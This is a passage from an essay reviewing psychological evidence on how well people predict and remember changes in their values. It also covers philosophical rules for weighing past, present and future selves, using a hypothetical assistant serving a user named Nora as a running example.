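The correlation over eighteen years (.45) is almost as high as the correlations over nine, so, as in the Dutch panel, most of the apparent change must be error or temporary ups and downs. Assume that reliability is the same in every wave and that the true correlation over both intervals is the product of the true correlations over each. Then

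**reliability = (.46 × .52) / .45 ≈ .53**

and the true correlation between the second and third waves is .52 / .53, or about .98. Most of the 0.97 points of "actual change" was therefore probably not lasting. The estimate needn't be exact for the shortfall in predictions to disappear. If the predictions contain no error of their own and the distribution of changes keeps its shape, any reliability below about .86 would be enough. This doesn't mean that the ups and downs were unreal, since people do go through bad months. But a person who predicts her usual level of satisfaction for a date ten years away isn't denying that she will have them.

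The memories seem less accurate. People's present and remembered ratings correlated at .42, which is lower than the .46 between the ratings they gave in the two waves, even though ratings made in one sitting should contain less error than ratings made in two. They also remembered their earlier lives as worse than they had said at the time, with an average rating of 7.45 instead of 7.91. This differs from the result for the young Americans, whose memories seemed to understate change, as one would expect from consistency bias. People may misremember their life satisfaction from nine years ago in different ways than their personality from a few months ago.

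People's later satisfaction ratings also correlated more strongly with their present ratings (.52) than with their expectations (.36). Their present satisfaction was therefore a better guide than their own predictions to who would be more satisfied nine years later. If values behave the same way, an assistant that plans by Nora's forecast of her values could do worse than one that assumes they won't change. Nobody has made this comparison for values over such a long period.

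### Expecting to improve

Random error has much less effect on the direction of average change. On average, the young Americans expected 0.22 standard deviations more improvement than they experienced, while their memories of past improvement were about right. Molouki and colleagues counted any increase in a trait or value as an improvement, because a separate group of 100 people had said they would welcome an increase in all five traits and every value except conformity. Urminsky says in an article by his business school, Chicago Booth, that people expect to change but "just think that the changes will be primarily improvements".

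The researchers attribute the underestimated change mostly to people who got worse. In the one-year group, people whose personality ratings fell had predicted a rise of 3.6 points on a 100-point scale but dropped 12.3, an error of 15.9. Those whose ratings rose had predicted a gain of 7.7 points and gained 13.1, an error of only 5.3. General optimism is enough to explain this difference, without any special blindness to decline. If everyone had made the average prediction, a rise of 5.7 points, the errors would have been 17.9 and 7.4, almost the same distance apart.

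Adults in their thirties, forties and fifties expected their life satisfaction to improve more than it did. Those in their sixties were accurate on average, and those in their seventies expected too much decline.

Other evidence counts against the idea that people think they have stopped changing. Gutral, Cypryańska and Nezlek (2022), in *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, asked 140 students aged 18 to 40 about the past or the next ten years. Those looking ahead expected to become more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable, as people that age tend to do. They expected to become more dependable and self-disciplined by about 1.1 points on a seven-point scale, while those looking back reported a rise of only 0.2.

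People may still underestimate how much personality changes in general. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, July 2026) reported that 887 American adults rated personality traits as changing less over a lifetime than nearly all of 20 other characteristics. In eight panels with 166,971 participants, average changes in personality were similar to, and often larger than, those in characteristics such as income, self-esteem and life satisfaction. The researchers corrected for the reliability of their scales, so measurement error doesn't explain the result. But the 887 adults answered on a scale from "not at all" to "a lot", so their ratings can show only that they misjudged personality relative to other characteristics. They were also rating the average person, and someone might think that personality in general is fixed but expect her own to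 improve.

### Differences between countries

Guo and Spina (2019), in *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*, found that British students, but not Chinese students in Macau, showed a gap between the change they reported in the past and the change they predicted for the future. If people everywhere found it hard to imagine changing, as Quoidbach and colleagues suggest, this gap should appear in every culture. Guo and Spina's study of values included 82 British and 135 Chinese students, who rated ten values on a nine-point scale and also rated directly, from 1 to 7, how much their values had changed or would change.

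| | Last ten years | Next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in ratings, British | 1.61 | 1.09 |
| Average change in ratings, Chinese | 1.18 | 1.10 |
| Direct answer, British | 5.10 | 3.83 |
| Direct answer, Chinese | 4.68 | 4.67 |

On the ratings, the British and Chinese groups predicted the same amount of change and differed only in that the British remembered more. This fits Guo and Spina's suggestion that Westerners may overestimate past change. The direct answers are less clear, because in them the British also expected less change than the Chinese did.

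These students were about 20, so ten years ago they were children, and the British students who said they had changed more since then than they would in the next ten years were probably right. Childhood can't be the whole explanation, since the Chinese students were even younger and reported no such difference. The gap also appeared when the researchers asked 47 other British students how much they had changed as a person in the last year (4.87) and would change in the next (3.83). Guo and Spina think it depends partly on how distant people feel from their past and future selves. British students felt further from their past selves than Chinese students did, and people who felt further from a past or future self reported more change.

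*We think we've changed more in the past than we will change* (Young, 2021) describes a comparison of Americans and Japanese by Brian Haas and Kazufumi Omura. Among about 5,000 middle-aged people, both nationalities reported more past change in life satisfaction, family relationships and work than they expected in the future, but the gap was larger for Americans. A second study of about 1,600 people found a similar difference for personality. Americans tended to judge their past selves harshly, and those with higher self-esteem reported more past change. This supports the idea that people exaggerate past change to feel that they have improved, although Guo and Spina found no sign that a tendency to rate oneself above others explained their results. Neither team measured actual change, so it is unclear which nationality was more accurate.

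### How much of this applies to values

None of these studies compared people's predictions of their values in ten years with the same people's values measured ten years later. The French and British samples show that Western adults expect much less change in their values than people remember, but they don't show that the predictions are too low.

The Dutch panel allows a check on the students' estimates. For the Millennials, the true correlation over twelve years was about .64 and the reliability about .53, so the typical lasting change in a value was around half a standard deviation of the observed scores. On the British and Chinese students' nine-point scale, that is 0.7 to 1 point if answers have a standard deviation of 1.5 to 2 points. The students predicted a change of about 1.1 points. The questionnaires and populations differ, and the Dutch estimate is rough, but the comparison gives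 no reason to think that young adults expect too little lasting change in their values. The British students remembered a change of 1.6 points, which looks too high, though their memories went back to childhood.

The young Americans' optimism is also hard to interpret for values, although counting every increase as an improvement makes some sense for traits such as emotional stability. Molouki and colleagues did not centre the value ratings on each person's average, so their results don't show whether participants expected all their values to matter more or expected their priorities to change.

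An assistant would need to know whether people can foresee which of their values will become more important to them and which less. The Dutch Millennials came to value stimulation less and security more. Ellenberg's argument would not justify a 28-year-old's prediction of no change in either, because she could have allowed for the typical direction of these changes. Quoidbach and colleagues collected predictions for each of ten values from hundreds of people in their twenties, but reported only the size of the expected changes, not whether people expected security to rise and stimulation to fall. The raw data are in a public archive, so researchers could check this without a new survey.

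## How well people remember their own past values

Nora's assistant could also ask her, at 40, what she cared about at 28. If it kept no record from that time, her memory may be the only evidence. People often misremember their earlier views, usually as closer to their present views than they were, and few notice. Nearly all the evidence for this concerns attitudes and preferences, though, so we can only infer that the same is true of values.

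### Working out the past from the present

In 1989 the psychologist Michael Ross proposed that people mostly reconstruct their past attitudes instead of retrieving them. Prislin (2000), in *On the effects of changes in group status*, sets out the steps. Someone who wonders whether her attitude has changed starts with what she thinks now. She then applies an *implicit theory*, a belief about whether attitudes of that kind tend to change, and adjusts her present attitude to fit:

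**recalled attitude = present attitude − change she believes has happened**

Her actual past attitude was her present attitude minus the change that really happened. Subtracting one from the other gives

**error in memory = actual change − believed change**

Suppose Nora rated the importance of security as 3 when she was 28 and 5 when she was 40. If, at 40, she assumes she hasn't changed, she will recall a 5. If she thinks her thirties made her more cautious by three points, she will recall a 2. She will correctly recall a 3 only if she happens to think her rating rose by two points.

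Ross's account therefore predicts two opposite errors. People who assume stability will remember too little change, which is consistency bias, and people who assume growth or decline will remember too much. Prislin describes an experiment by Conway and Ross (1984) that found the second error. Students who took a study skills course expected to improve but hardly did. Afterwards they remembered their original skills as worse than they had reported at the start, which made the course look successful. Ross and others also asked women to recall symptoms they had recorded daily. The more strongly a woman believed that menstruation causes distress, the more she exaggerated her symptoms when recalling her last period.

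This could explain why the Americans in the MIDUS survey remembered their earlier lives as less satisfying than they had said at the time. If they assumed life had been getting better, they would have estimated their past satisfaction by starting from their present ratings and adjusting downwards.

An account that allows for errors in both directions can explain almost any result after the fact. *Implicit Theories and Context in Personal Recollection*, a study of how Romanians remember their political and economic past, points out that Ross accepted that people apply their theories only under certain conditions, but did not explore those conditions. The two experiments above avoid the problem because the researchers either created the belief in change or measured it separately, which most studies of political memory don't do.

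Another explanation, from Prislin, is that people exaggerate the stability of their attitudes partly because others think better of those who don't waver. Lowenthal and Loewenstein (2001), in *Can Voters Predict Changes in Their Own Attitudes?*, add that people who are worked up about an issue find it hard to imagine having been calm about it. Both explanations are compatible with Ross's, and studies of attitudes seldom separate them.

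### Changes that people did not notice

Bem and McConnell (1970) had students write essays against a position the students held, which tends to shift people's views towards the essay. They then asked some students for their present attitude and others to recall the attitude they had reported before writing. The recalled attitudes matched the new ones, so the students seemed unaware that they had changed. This is strong evidence for consistency bias because the researchers caused the change, so it wasn't just noise, and the students who recalled their old attitude had not first been asked for their new one.

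Outside the laboratory, researchers have to compare memories with old survey answers. Markus (1986) used a panel of American parents and children who gave their views on subjects such as welfare spending and equality for women in 1973 and 1982, and who also tried in 1982 to recall their 1973 answers. Their views had been fairly stable, but they remembered even less change than there had been, and their recollections correlated more strongly with their 1982 views than with their actual 1973 answers. Parents perceived more change in their own views than their children did in theirs, although the two generations had changed by similar amounts. Lowenthal and Loewenstein attribute this to a common belief that people grow more conservative with age.

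Niemi, Katz and Newman (1980) studied party identification, where a change is easier to define. About 78% of their American respondents named the same party in 1972 and 1976. Of those, 96% correctly said they hadn't changed. But 91% of the people who had changed also said they hadn't. Out of 100 respondents, the numbers would be roughly:

| | Said they had not changed | Said they had changed |
|---|---|---|
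| Gave the same party both times | 75 | 3 |
| Gave a different party | 20 | 2 |

Of the 95 people who said they had always supported the same party, 20 (21%) had given a different answer four years earlier. A researcher would have estimated 22% without asking them anything, so their claim was almost no evidence that they had not changed.

Researchers ran a Dutch panel, *Sociaal Culturele Ontwikkelingen in Nederland, SOCON panel 1995-2006*, mainly to test how well people remember their past attitudes. In 2006 they went back to people from a nationally representative survey of 1995. Jaspers, Lubbers and De Graaf (2009), in *Measuring Once Twice*, compared the attitudes these people had expressed in 1995 towards euthanasia, homosexuality and the presence of migrants with what they remembered in 2006. They found a strong consistency bias and an "aggregate trend bias", in which the recalled answers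 misrepresented how opinion in the whole group had changed.

A consistency bias produces a trend bias only if people's errors don't cancel out in the average. They would cancel out if as many people had become more tolerant as less tolerant. But if most people had moved the same way and each remembered only half of their own change, the group would seem to have moved half as far as it did. People can also overestimate how much they have changed. Someone who knows that the country has become more tolerant may assume that she was once less tolerant herself, even if she wasn't.

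Jaspers and colleagues still found recalled attitudes promising for studying what causes attitudes, because models using them gave mostly similar results to models using the original answers. Recall errors that make one person's history unreliable may have little effect on comparisons between groups.

### Memory during the 2016 American election

In May 2016, during the presidential campaign, another team of psychologists surveyed 602 American adults recruited online. They surveyed 414 of them again just before the election and 329 in January 2017. Each time, participants rated four candidates from 0 to 100. In the second and third surveys, they also tried to recall their previous ratings.

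Participants' memories followed their present ratings more closely than the ratings they were trying to recall. In a regression for the second survey, the standardised coefficient was .58 for the present rating and .37 for the earlier one. The figures for the third survey were almost identical.

That comparison seems to show a large bias, but noise could produce it. Suppose nobody's true attitude changes and that it accounts for a share s of the variance in ratings, with the rest being fluctuation. Suppose also that people remember their true attitude correctly on average, except that a fraction k of today's fluctuation also affects the rating they recall. If recalled ratings vary as much as the others, the coefficients will be

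**earlier rating: s(1 − k) / (1 + s)**

**present rating: (s + k) / (1 + s)**

With s = .85 and k = .2, these are .37 and .57, almost exactly what the researchers found. Participants gave their present ratings shortly before the recalled ones, so a small carry-over of this kind is likely. The same problem affects the correlations Markus reported.

Group averages are better evidence, because random errors mostly cancel out. In May, Democrats who preferred someone other than Hillary Clinton rated her 42 on average. On the eve of the election they rated her 51 and remembered their May rating as 47, so they recalled less than half of the rise. Republicans who hadn't backed Donald Trump in the primaries rated him 38 before the election and 48 after it, when they remembered their earlier rating as 46. The Republican figures are less reliable, because the group had only 65 people and some dropped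 out between the surveys.

People remembered their choices better than their ratings. About 90% of Democrats correctly recalled whether they had supported Clinton in May. The researchers had expected people to falsely recall supporting the eventual nominee more often than a loser, but found no such difference among Democrats. Among Republicans, 25% of those who had not preferred Trump later recalled preferring him, while 13% of his early supporters recalled preferring someone else. This difference could be due to chance. Nora may therefore correctly remember turning down a permanent job at 28 even if she misremembers how much she disliked the idea.

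After the researchers explained the bias, only 24% of participants accepted that it might have affected them. The researchers counted the rest as unaware, including people whose answers did not mention memory, so the result overstates how many people denied being affected. Still, some people whose rating of Clinton or Trump had moved by more than 30 points wrote that they felt the same as before.

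Confidence is not a dependable sign of accuracy either. In the Dutch study, people who were more certain of their memories recalled their attitudes better, but in the American one, more confident people's memories followed their present attitudes slightly more closely. The American researchers also tested whether people who like to be consistent showed more bias, and found no sign that they did. They measured that preference with only three questions, so this is weak evidence against Prislin's suggestion that people are motivated to appear stable.

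### Voters who predicted and recalled their positions

Lowenthal and Loewenstein tested how well the same people predicted and remembered changes in their own political views. They telephoned 219 registered voters in Pennsylvania in August 1996 and reached 163 of them again in October. The voters rated, from 0 to 100, their support for a welfare reform, the importance of the environment, and the two main presidential candidates, Bill Clinton and Bob Dole. In August they also estimated the chance that each rating would move by at least 10 points within two months. In October they said whether they had changed their views.

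The last two columns of this table, calculated from the published results, show how many people had actually moved by 10 points or more, grouped by what they said in October.

| | Expected to change | Changed by 10 points or more | Said they had changed | Had changed, among those who said no | Had changed, among those who said yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare reform | 30% | 55% | 18% | 56% | 52% |
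| Environment | 18% | 47% | 13% | 46% | 55% |
| Clinton | 28% | 53% | 25% | 51% | 58% |
| Dole | 33% | 47% | 27% | 49% | 44% |

On each topic, about half of the voters had changed, whether or not they said they had. The differences between the last two columns could be due to chance, since only 20 to 43 people said they had changed on any one topic. Voters' predictions were slightly better than their memories, but were significantly related to actual change only for the environment, not for welfare reform or either candidate.

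The study probably makes voters look more mistaken than they were. If ratings fluctuate randomly around a fixed attitude with a standard deviation of 10.5 points, half will differ by 10 points or more between two interviews. Lowenthal and Loewenstein acknowledge that measurement error might explain the results, but point out that 7% of ratings moved by 50 points or more. Random fluctuation with a standard deviation of 10.5 points would almost never produce shifts that large, though a voter misunderstanding the scale might.

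The questions also differed, because the August one specified a change of 10 points and the October one only asked whether people had changed their support. A voter who moved from 62 to 74 could reasonably say her support hadn't changed. The predictions have the same flaw as the French ones about best friends, because a voter who correctly gave herself a 47% chance of changing was counted as predicting no change.

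### Wishes about medical treatment

Forgetting a change matters more when someone's medical care depends on it. Gready and colleagues (2000) and Sharman and colleagues (2008) studied how people would want doctors to treat them if they became seriously ill. Many people's wishes changed over the years, but most believed they had always held their current ones. These preferences about particular treatments can change without any change in values, for example when someone learns what a ventilator involves.

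This casts doubt on studies that ask people whether their wishes have changed. *Stability of end-of-life preferences in relation to health status and life-events* followed Dutch people with an advance directive, a document stating which treatments they would accept if they could no longer decide. In each of four surveys, about 97% or 98% of those who had recently been through a major life event said their wishes had stayed the same or become stronger. If they noticed changes no better than the Americans who switched party, about a fifth could have changed their wishes and 95% would still have reported no change. Their wishes may have been stable, since people who write a directive have probably thought about it carefully, but only comparing their answers over time could confirm this.

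*Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time* reviewed 39 studies, of which 31 tracked preferences over time and only four looked back at how those preferences had changed.

People can forget even changes they made deliberately. In *Patients' choices regarding online access to laboratory, radiology and pathology test results*, patients could choose how soon a hospital's website would show them their results. Four patients who had changed this setting couldn't remember doing so. Three said they preferred to see results as soon as possible, although they had originally chosen a longer delay. Four people are too few to show how common this is, but the case is close to Nora's, because the hospital's system held a record of choices the patients had forgotten.

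### From attitudes to values

Bem and McConnell, Markus, Jaspers and colleagues, and the two election studies all measured attitudes rather than values. Party identification is a lasting loyalty, but it isn't a value either. The closest evidence comes from Molouki and colleagues' study of young Americans, who seemed to have forgotten changes in their values and personality, but measurement error probably accounts for much of that apparent change.

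The same bias probably affects how people remember their values. Prislin points out that outside evidence can correct a false memory, and values leave less of this evidence than many attitudes do. A voter can check whom she campaigned for, but nothing in Nora's papers shows how much she valued novelty compared with security at 28. People may also see their values as part of who they are, and so assume they have always held them.

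However, people don't always assume that their values are stable. In the research on the end-of-history illusion, French adults remembered a good deal of change in their values over ten years, and British students remembered more change than they expected in the future. If people see their values as something they have grown into, Ross's account predicts that they will exaggerate how much those values have changed. A widely shared theory about how people change can also be right. Young Dutch adults did come to value security more and stimulation less, so a 40-year-old who assumes that she used to be more adventurous will often be correct, even if she doesn't remember being so.

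Consistency bias is therefore well supported for political attitudes, but nobody has shown which of the two errors is more common for values. Researchers could find out by asking members of the Dutch values panel to reproduce their 2008 answers, and separately asking how they think people's values change with age.

### What an old answer is worth

If Nora tells her assistant that she has always wanted a quiet life, that is good evidence of what she wants now but weak evidence of what she wanted at 28. An answer she gave at 28 may also be a poor guide to what she wanted then, but it is better evidence of whether she has changed, because a memory built on her present attitude will show no change even if she has changed a lot.

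The Dutch panel makes a rough comparison possible. With a reliability of .53, fluctuation makes up .47 of the variance in answers. If the true correlation over twelve years is r, and people's true positions are equally spread out at both times, the variance of their true changes relative to one another is

**2 × .53 × (1 − r)**

which is .18 for the whole panel (r = .83) and .38 for the Millennials (r = .64). The typical error in estimating someone's position twelve years earlier, in standard deviations of the answers, is then:

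| Evidence about the earlier position | All ages | Millennials |
|---|---|---|
| One answer from that time | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Average of three answers from that time | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| A memory that repeats her usual present position | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| A memory that repeats today's answer | 0.81 | 0.92 |

A single old answer is a more accurate guide to Nora's past values than a memory that copies whatever she says today. But it is less accurate than a memory based on her usual present position, because twelve years of real change typically add less error than the fluctuation in one answer. In the panel as a whole, three old answers do about as well as the best memory, and among people who were young at the start they do clearly better. These figures leave out changes that everyone shares, which would make the memories less accurate but wouldn't affect the old answers.

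A difference between one old answer and one new one doesn't prove that Nora has changed, either. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) reports that longer panels suggest most instability in political answers is random. Some people who seemed to have forgotten a change of attitude may therefore have been right that they never changed.

Prompts meant to help people remember their past attitudes can make their recall less accurate. Van der Vaart's *Testing a Cue-list to Aid Attitude Recall in Surveys* used a Dutch survey of 1,187 young adults who had said in 1987 how pleasant or unpleasant they would find it to be unemployed. In 1991 they tried to recall that answer, and a random half first heard a list of advantages and disadvantages of unemployment, such as having more time and less money. Among people who had been unemployed in 1987, but not among the others,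 the list made recalled answers agree less with the original ones and look more favourable to unemployment. Van der Vaart suggests that it drew their attention to advantages they would otherwise have overlooked. An assistant that prompts Nora with reasons why she might once have liked short contracts could likewise give her a false memory of having liked them.

Van der Vaart also warns that the original answer isn't always true. Someone may have hidden an unpopular opinion when asked in 1987 and remembered it correctly in 1991.

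A record is more useful if it includes the person's reasons. *Same, same, but different?* asked older adults twice to choose and rank cards describing what would matter to them at the end of life, and analysed 12 participants' explanations. Some chose different cards but reasoned much as before, while others kept the same card but changed their argument. One participant who wanted to avoid being short of breath described an uncle who used to lock him in a hot, damp drying closet. Others changed cards because they had come to understand the words differently or had since settled the matter. The rankings alone would have shown that these participants' preferences had changed, but not whether their values had.

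## Whether past, present or future preferences should count

Even if Nora had a complete and accurate record of her values at every age, her assistant would still need a rule for choosing between them when they conflict. Philosophers have proposed several, mostly for people making their own choices. They call a person as she is at one time a *time-slice*, or a *self*. These terms make it easier to ask what Nora at 40 owes to Nora at 28, but they also suggest that she is several people, and some of the arguments work only if that is literally true.

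### Only present aims

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, defends a form of the *present-aim theory*, on which what someone has most reason to do depends on what she wants now. Its main rival is the *self-interest theory*, on which she has most reason to do whatever would be best for her over her whole life. The present-aim theory has three versions:

- The *instrumental* version considers her present desires, whatever they are.
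- The *deliberative* version considers the desires she would have now if she knew the facts and were thinking clearly.
- The *critical* version, which Parfit prefers, adds that some desires may be irrational and that reason may require others.

Parfit's main argument uses a case in which he chooses a painful death to save several strangers. If he had refused, he would have felt no remorse and the rest of his life would have been well worth living. The choice is therefore worse for him, and the self-interest theory implies that it is irrational. But he cares more about the strangers' survival than about his own, and he thinks this desire is no less rational than concern for oneself. He thinks the same of an artist who gives up comfort to produce a masterpiece.

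The argument shows that a person may put other aims ahead of her own long-term good, but not that she may ignore her future. The present-aim theory therefore differs from living for the moment. Suppose someone in agony can stop the pain for a few minutes by pressing a button, but doing so will cause fifty more years of it. If only her present state of mind mattered, she should press it, which Parfit calls absurd. A present-aim theorist can avoid this conclusion because people's present aims include not suffering later.

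The hard case is someone who lacks that desire, such as Parfit's Proximus. He knows the facts, thinks clearly, and regularly accepts a much worse pain later to avoid a mild one soon, without ever regretting this bias. He is perfectly rational on the instrumental version. On the critical version, he is irrational only if we add that reason requires equal concern for every part of one's life. It's unclear how much this requirement would help Nora's later self. At 28 she might accept that she should care about her well-being at 40, and still think that a mortgage and a quiet office could never be good for anyone. Her later preferences would count only if well-being consists at least partly in getting what one wants at the time.

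### Equal concern for every time

The usual case for *temporal neutrality*, the view that timing alone doesn't change how much something matters, starts with pain. A toothache next year will hurt as much as the same toothache today, so its date is no reason to care about it less. The philosopher Thomas Nagel made a similar argument about reasons for action in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). If Nora will have a reason to want a pension at 65, she has a reason to save for it now, whether or not she wants to.

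Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian moral philosopher, noticed that this reasoning is hard to confine to one life. If an egoist can ask why she should give up her own happiness for someone else's, he argued, she can equally ask why she should give up a present pleasure for a greater one in the future. Parfit builds on this. Under the self-interest theory, Nora may favour herself over other people but may not favour today over next year. A defender of the theory can't justify this difference by saying that a later pain hurts just as much, because someone else's pain hurts just as much too. Followed consistently, the argument from pain supports equal concern for everybody, not only for every part of one's own life.

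Temporal neutrality also faces a hard case. Someone wakes in hospital with no memory of the previous day. The nurse says that he either had a ten-hour operation yesterday or will have a one-hour operation later today, in either case without anaesthetic. A neutral person should hope for the one-hour operation, because his life will then contain nine fewer hours of agony. Almost everyone would hope for the ten-hour operation, because it would be over. It is hard to defend this preference by saying that people can't change the past, because a prisoner who knows he will be tortured this afternoon can't change that either, and he doesn't treat it as if it were over. Parfit concludes that anyone who says timing never matters must call it irrational to be relieved that the pain is past, which most people would find hard to believe.

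Neutrality may not be right about values, even if it is right about pain. A toothache is bad in the same way at 28 and at 40, but when Nora's values change, so does the standard for judging what is good. Nagel discussed a young man who prizes spontaneity and risk but expects to prize security and status in twenty years. Nagel thought the man should allow for his later values if he regards them all as matters of taste, but may refuse to give the later ones any weight if he is convinced they are worthless.

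### Desires a person no longer has

Temporal neutrality, or equal concern for all times in a person's life, would have to include the past. When Parfit was young, he wanted above all to be a poet, and this desire did not depend on his continuing to have it. Years later, he no longer had it. If his good consists in the fulfilment of his desires, temporal neutrality implies that he still has a reason to write poems, even though he no longer wants to. Parfit finds this implausible, and argues that anyone who accepts this account of a person's good should give up temporal neutrality.

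Many desires don't raise the problem, because they are conditional on lasting. Someone who wants strawberries tomorrow usually wants them only if she still feels like eating them then. The dispute is about unconditional desires like the poet's. Bruckner, in *Present desire satisfaction and past well-being*, argues that satisfying desires a person no longer holds affects her well-being. The University of Oxford's *Past Desires and Well-being*, a talk on the same question, concludes that people who equate well-being with fulfilled desires have to reject that claim. Rønnow-Rasmussen, in *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*, examines the positions open to someone who wants to maximise preference satisfaction and finds that each creates new problems.

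Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, discusses a deathbed case from Parfit and James Griffin. Bill is a lifelong atheist, proud of facing death without religion, but in his last hours he is terrified and wants a priest. Many people feel he shouldn't call one, which seems to show that his past values count. Pettigrew thinks instead that Bill's values have not changed and fear is tempting him to act against them. By contrast, few would object if a woman who had sincerely converted on a trip to the Vatican called a priest as she lay dying from a car accident on the way home.

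Pettigrew's own argument for counting past preferences rests on gratitude. Roshni's grandmother gave up her painting and her walks to teach her, and hoped she would go to university. The grandmother is now dead, and Roshni leans slightly against going. She could reasonably let her grandmother's wish tip the balance. Pettigrew compares her with Blandine, who spent her youth practising music and studying so that she could support herself as a musician. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music, and now she wants to study physics. Her earlier selves made the sacrifices that got her the university place, so he thinks that she, too, should give their wishes some weight, and more weight the more they gave up.

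The obvious objection is that Blandine changed her mind, whereas Roshni's grandmother never did. Pettigrew answers that each of Blandine's earlier selves also kept its values for as long as it existed. His answer will persuade only someone who already thinks of a person as a series of selves. On the ordinary view, Blandine has released herself from her old plans and has no obligation to anyone to follow them.

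His definition of sacrifice also has the odd result that a past self has the best claim to influence a decision when it was content to leave that decision open. To prevent people from doing favours in order to put others in their debt, he excludes any cost that someone bears in the hope of getting something back. If Nora learnt Portuguese at 28 so that she would one day work in Lisbon, she was investing in her own plan, and her later self owes her younger self nothing. Her younger self's wish to work in Lisbon gains some weight only if she learnt the language to give her later self more choice, because that counts as a sacrifice.

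### A weighted sum

Pettigrew's general proposal is that a person should choose as if on behalf of a group made up of all her selves. A *utility* is a number for how much a self values an outcome. For each way things might turn out, she takes a weighted average of her selves' utilities. She then multiplies each average by the probability she now gives to that outcome, and adds up the results:

**V(a) = Σ P(s given a) × [α₁U₁(a, s) + α₂U₂(a, s) + … + αₙUₙ(a, s)]**

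Here a is an option, s is a possible course of events, U₁ to Uₙ are the utilities of her successive selves, and the weights α₁ to αₙ add up to 1. The formula uses only the present self's probabilities because her current beliefs should already take account of what she learnt earlier. Similarly, a group has no grounds to object if its chair relies on the best available evidence, though it would if she consulted only her own values.

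Suppose Nora is 34 and has to choose between an adventurous job and a secure one. Suppose also that we know how she rated both jobs at 28 and how she will rate them at 40, and that her choice won't change these ratings.

| | Adventurous job | Secure job |
|---|---|---|
| Past self (28) | 9 | 2 |
| Present self (34) | 8 | 5 |
| Future self (40) | 3 | 9 |
| **Present self only** | **8** | 5 |
| **Present and future equally** | 5.5 | **7** |
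| **All three equally** | **6.7** | 5.3 |

The answer changes from adventure to security and back again, although none of her ratings has changed. In general, adventure wins when

**7 × past weight + 3 × present weight > 6 × future weight**

If the past self has no weight, security outweighs adventure once the future self has more than a third of the weight. If the present and future selves have equal weights, the past self needs about 18% of the total for adventure to outweigh security.

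Counting all three selves equally is also less neutral than it sounds, because the result depends on how many selves there are. If every year from 19 to 74 counts as one self, and Nora rates adventure 9 and security 2 in each year before 34, then adventure 3 and security 9 in each year after it, the averages are 4.7 for adventure and 7.1 for security. Weighting every year equally favours security because she has more years ahead of her than behind her.

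Pettigrew thinks reason alone places few limits on the weights. He suggests giving more weight to selves with whom the present self has a stronger connection, whether through past sacrifices, shared memories and beliefs, or similar values. Giving more weight to selves with similar values brings the method back closer to the present-aim theory. Nora's future self disagrees with her present self about the jobs, so it gets less weight. Once it has less than a third of their combined weight, the present self's preference prevails unless the past self objects.

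Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, doubts that Pettigrew's theory gives much guidance. In one of his examples, Fernando can make a binding promise to give a tenth of his pension to charity, knowing that when he retires he will want to spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew's weights favour the promise, because Fernando's present self is the charitable one. Burri also imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will want to give to charity later. Under the same weights, she should commit the money to portraits. If that seems wrong, it is probably because charity is the better cause, and the weights reflect that judgement only if someone builds it into them.

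### When a choice creates its own supporter

So far Nora's future self has been the same whichever job she takes. It may not be. If years of travel kept her adventurous, and years in an office made her cautious, she would have two possible future selves:

| | Rating of adventurous job | Rating of secure job |
|---|---|---|
| Future self after the adventurous job | 8 | 3 |
| Future self after the secure job | 3 | 9 |

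Nora would be glad of either choice at 40, so her approval then can't decide between them. Pettigrew argues that her future self's rating of the job she didn't take shouldn't count. On his view, we should compare the adventurous self's rating of the adventurous job (8) with the cautious self's rating of the secure one (9). With equal weights for present and future, adventure now scores (8 + 8)/2 = 8 and security (5 + 9)/2 = 7. Adventure has overtaken security because the future self who would have hated the travelling will never exist if Nora takes the adventurous job. With all three selves weighted equally, adventure wins by more, 8.3 to 5.3.

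Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for Changing Selves*, considers the opposite situation, in which a man knows that he will prefer to be single if he marries and married if he stays single. He similarly concludes that how someone would have felt about a life he never led is irrelevant.

It can make sense to choose one option even if you will prefer the other whichever you pick. Suppose a diner must choose between two menus. The first serves lemon sorbet, with a pill that makes him love sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more. The second serves chocolate ice cream, with a pill that makes him hate both, but chocolate slightly less. He will prefer chocolate to sorbet either way, but he should choose the sorbet menu because he will love what he eats. Bykvist's *Well-being and Changing Preferences* examines a conflict that the menus also illustrate. Chocolate is better for him in both cases if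 preferences determine what is better for someone, but only the sorbet menu gives him anything good if desires determine what is good for him.

However, judging each life by the values of the person who would live it favors adapting to almost anything. Pettigrew describes Aneri, who is choosing between the police and a job in conservation. She rates the conservation job at 6 and always will. She and her past self rate police work at 2, but if she joined the police she would come to rate it at 18. Police work then scores higher overall if her future self gets more than a quarter of the weight, and her future self gets a third if all three selves count equally. By the same arithmetic, someone in an oppressive country might do best to learn to like oppression, even if she could have reduced it instead. Pettigrew finds that monstrous, and it is one of his reasons for giving less weight to selves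 whose values are far from the present self's.

He presents Aneri's change as something psychologists have observed, citing a study of police trainees by Bardi and others. But that study found evidence that conformists join the police, not that police work makes people conformist. Migration and some kinds of work do seem to change values, so the philosophical problem remains, but people may overestimate how much a career will change them.

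### Putting different selves on one scale

These sums make sense only if a 9 from Nora at 28 means the same as a 9 from Nora at 40. Economists and philosophers usually measure utility by the risks someone would take. If Nora is indifferent between a secure job and a gamble with a 70% chance of her best outcome and a 30% chance of her worst, the job lies 70% of the way from her worst outcome to her best. But the numbers given to the best and worst outcomes are arbitrary, so averaging the scores of two selves without a common scale is like averaging London's temperature in Celsius with New York's in Fahrenheit.

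The choice of unit can change the answer. In the original job example, where the future self is the same whichever job the person takes, security beat adventure when the present and future selves had equal weights. Adventure would win if one point on the future self's scale stood for less than half as much as one point on the present self's. The zero point makes no difference in that example, because adding a constant to the future self's ratings helps both jobs equally. But when each job creates a different future self, adding 3 points to the cautious self's ratings alone raises security from 7 to 8.5 and puts it ahead of adventure.

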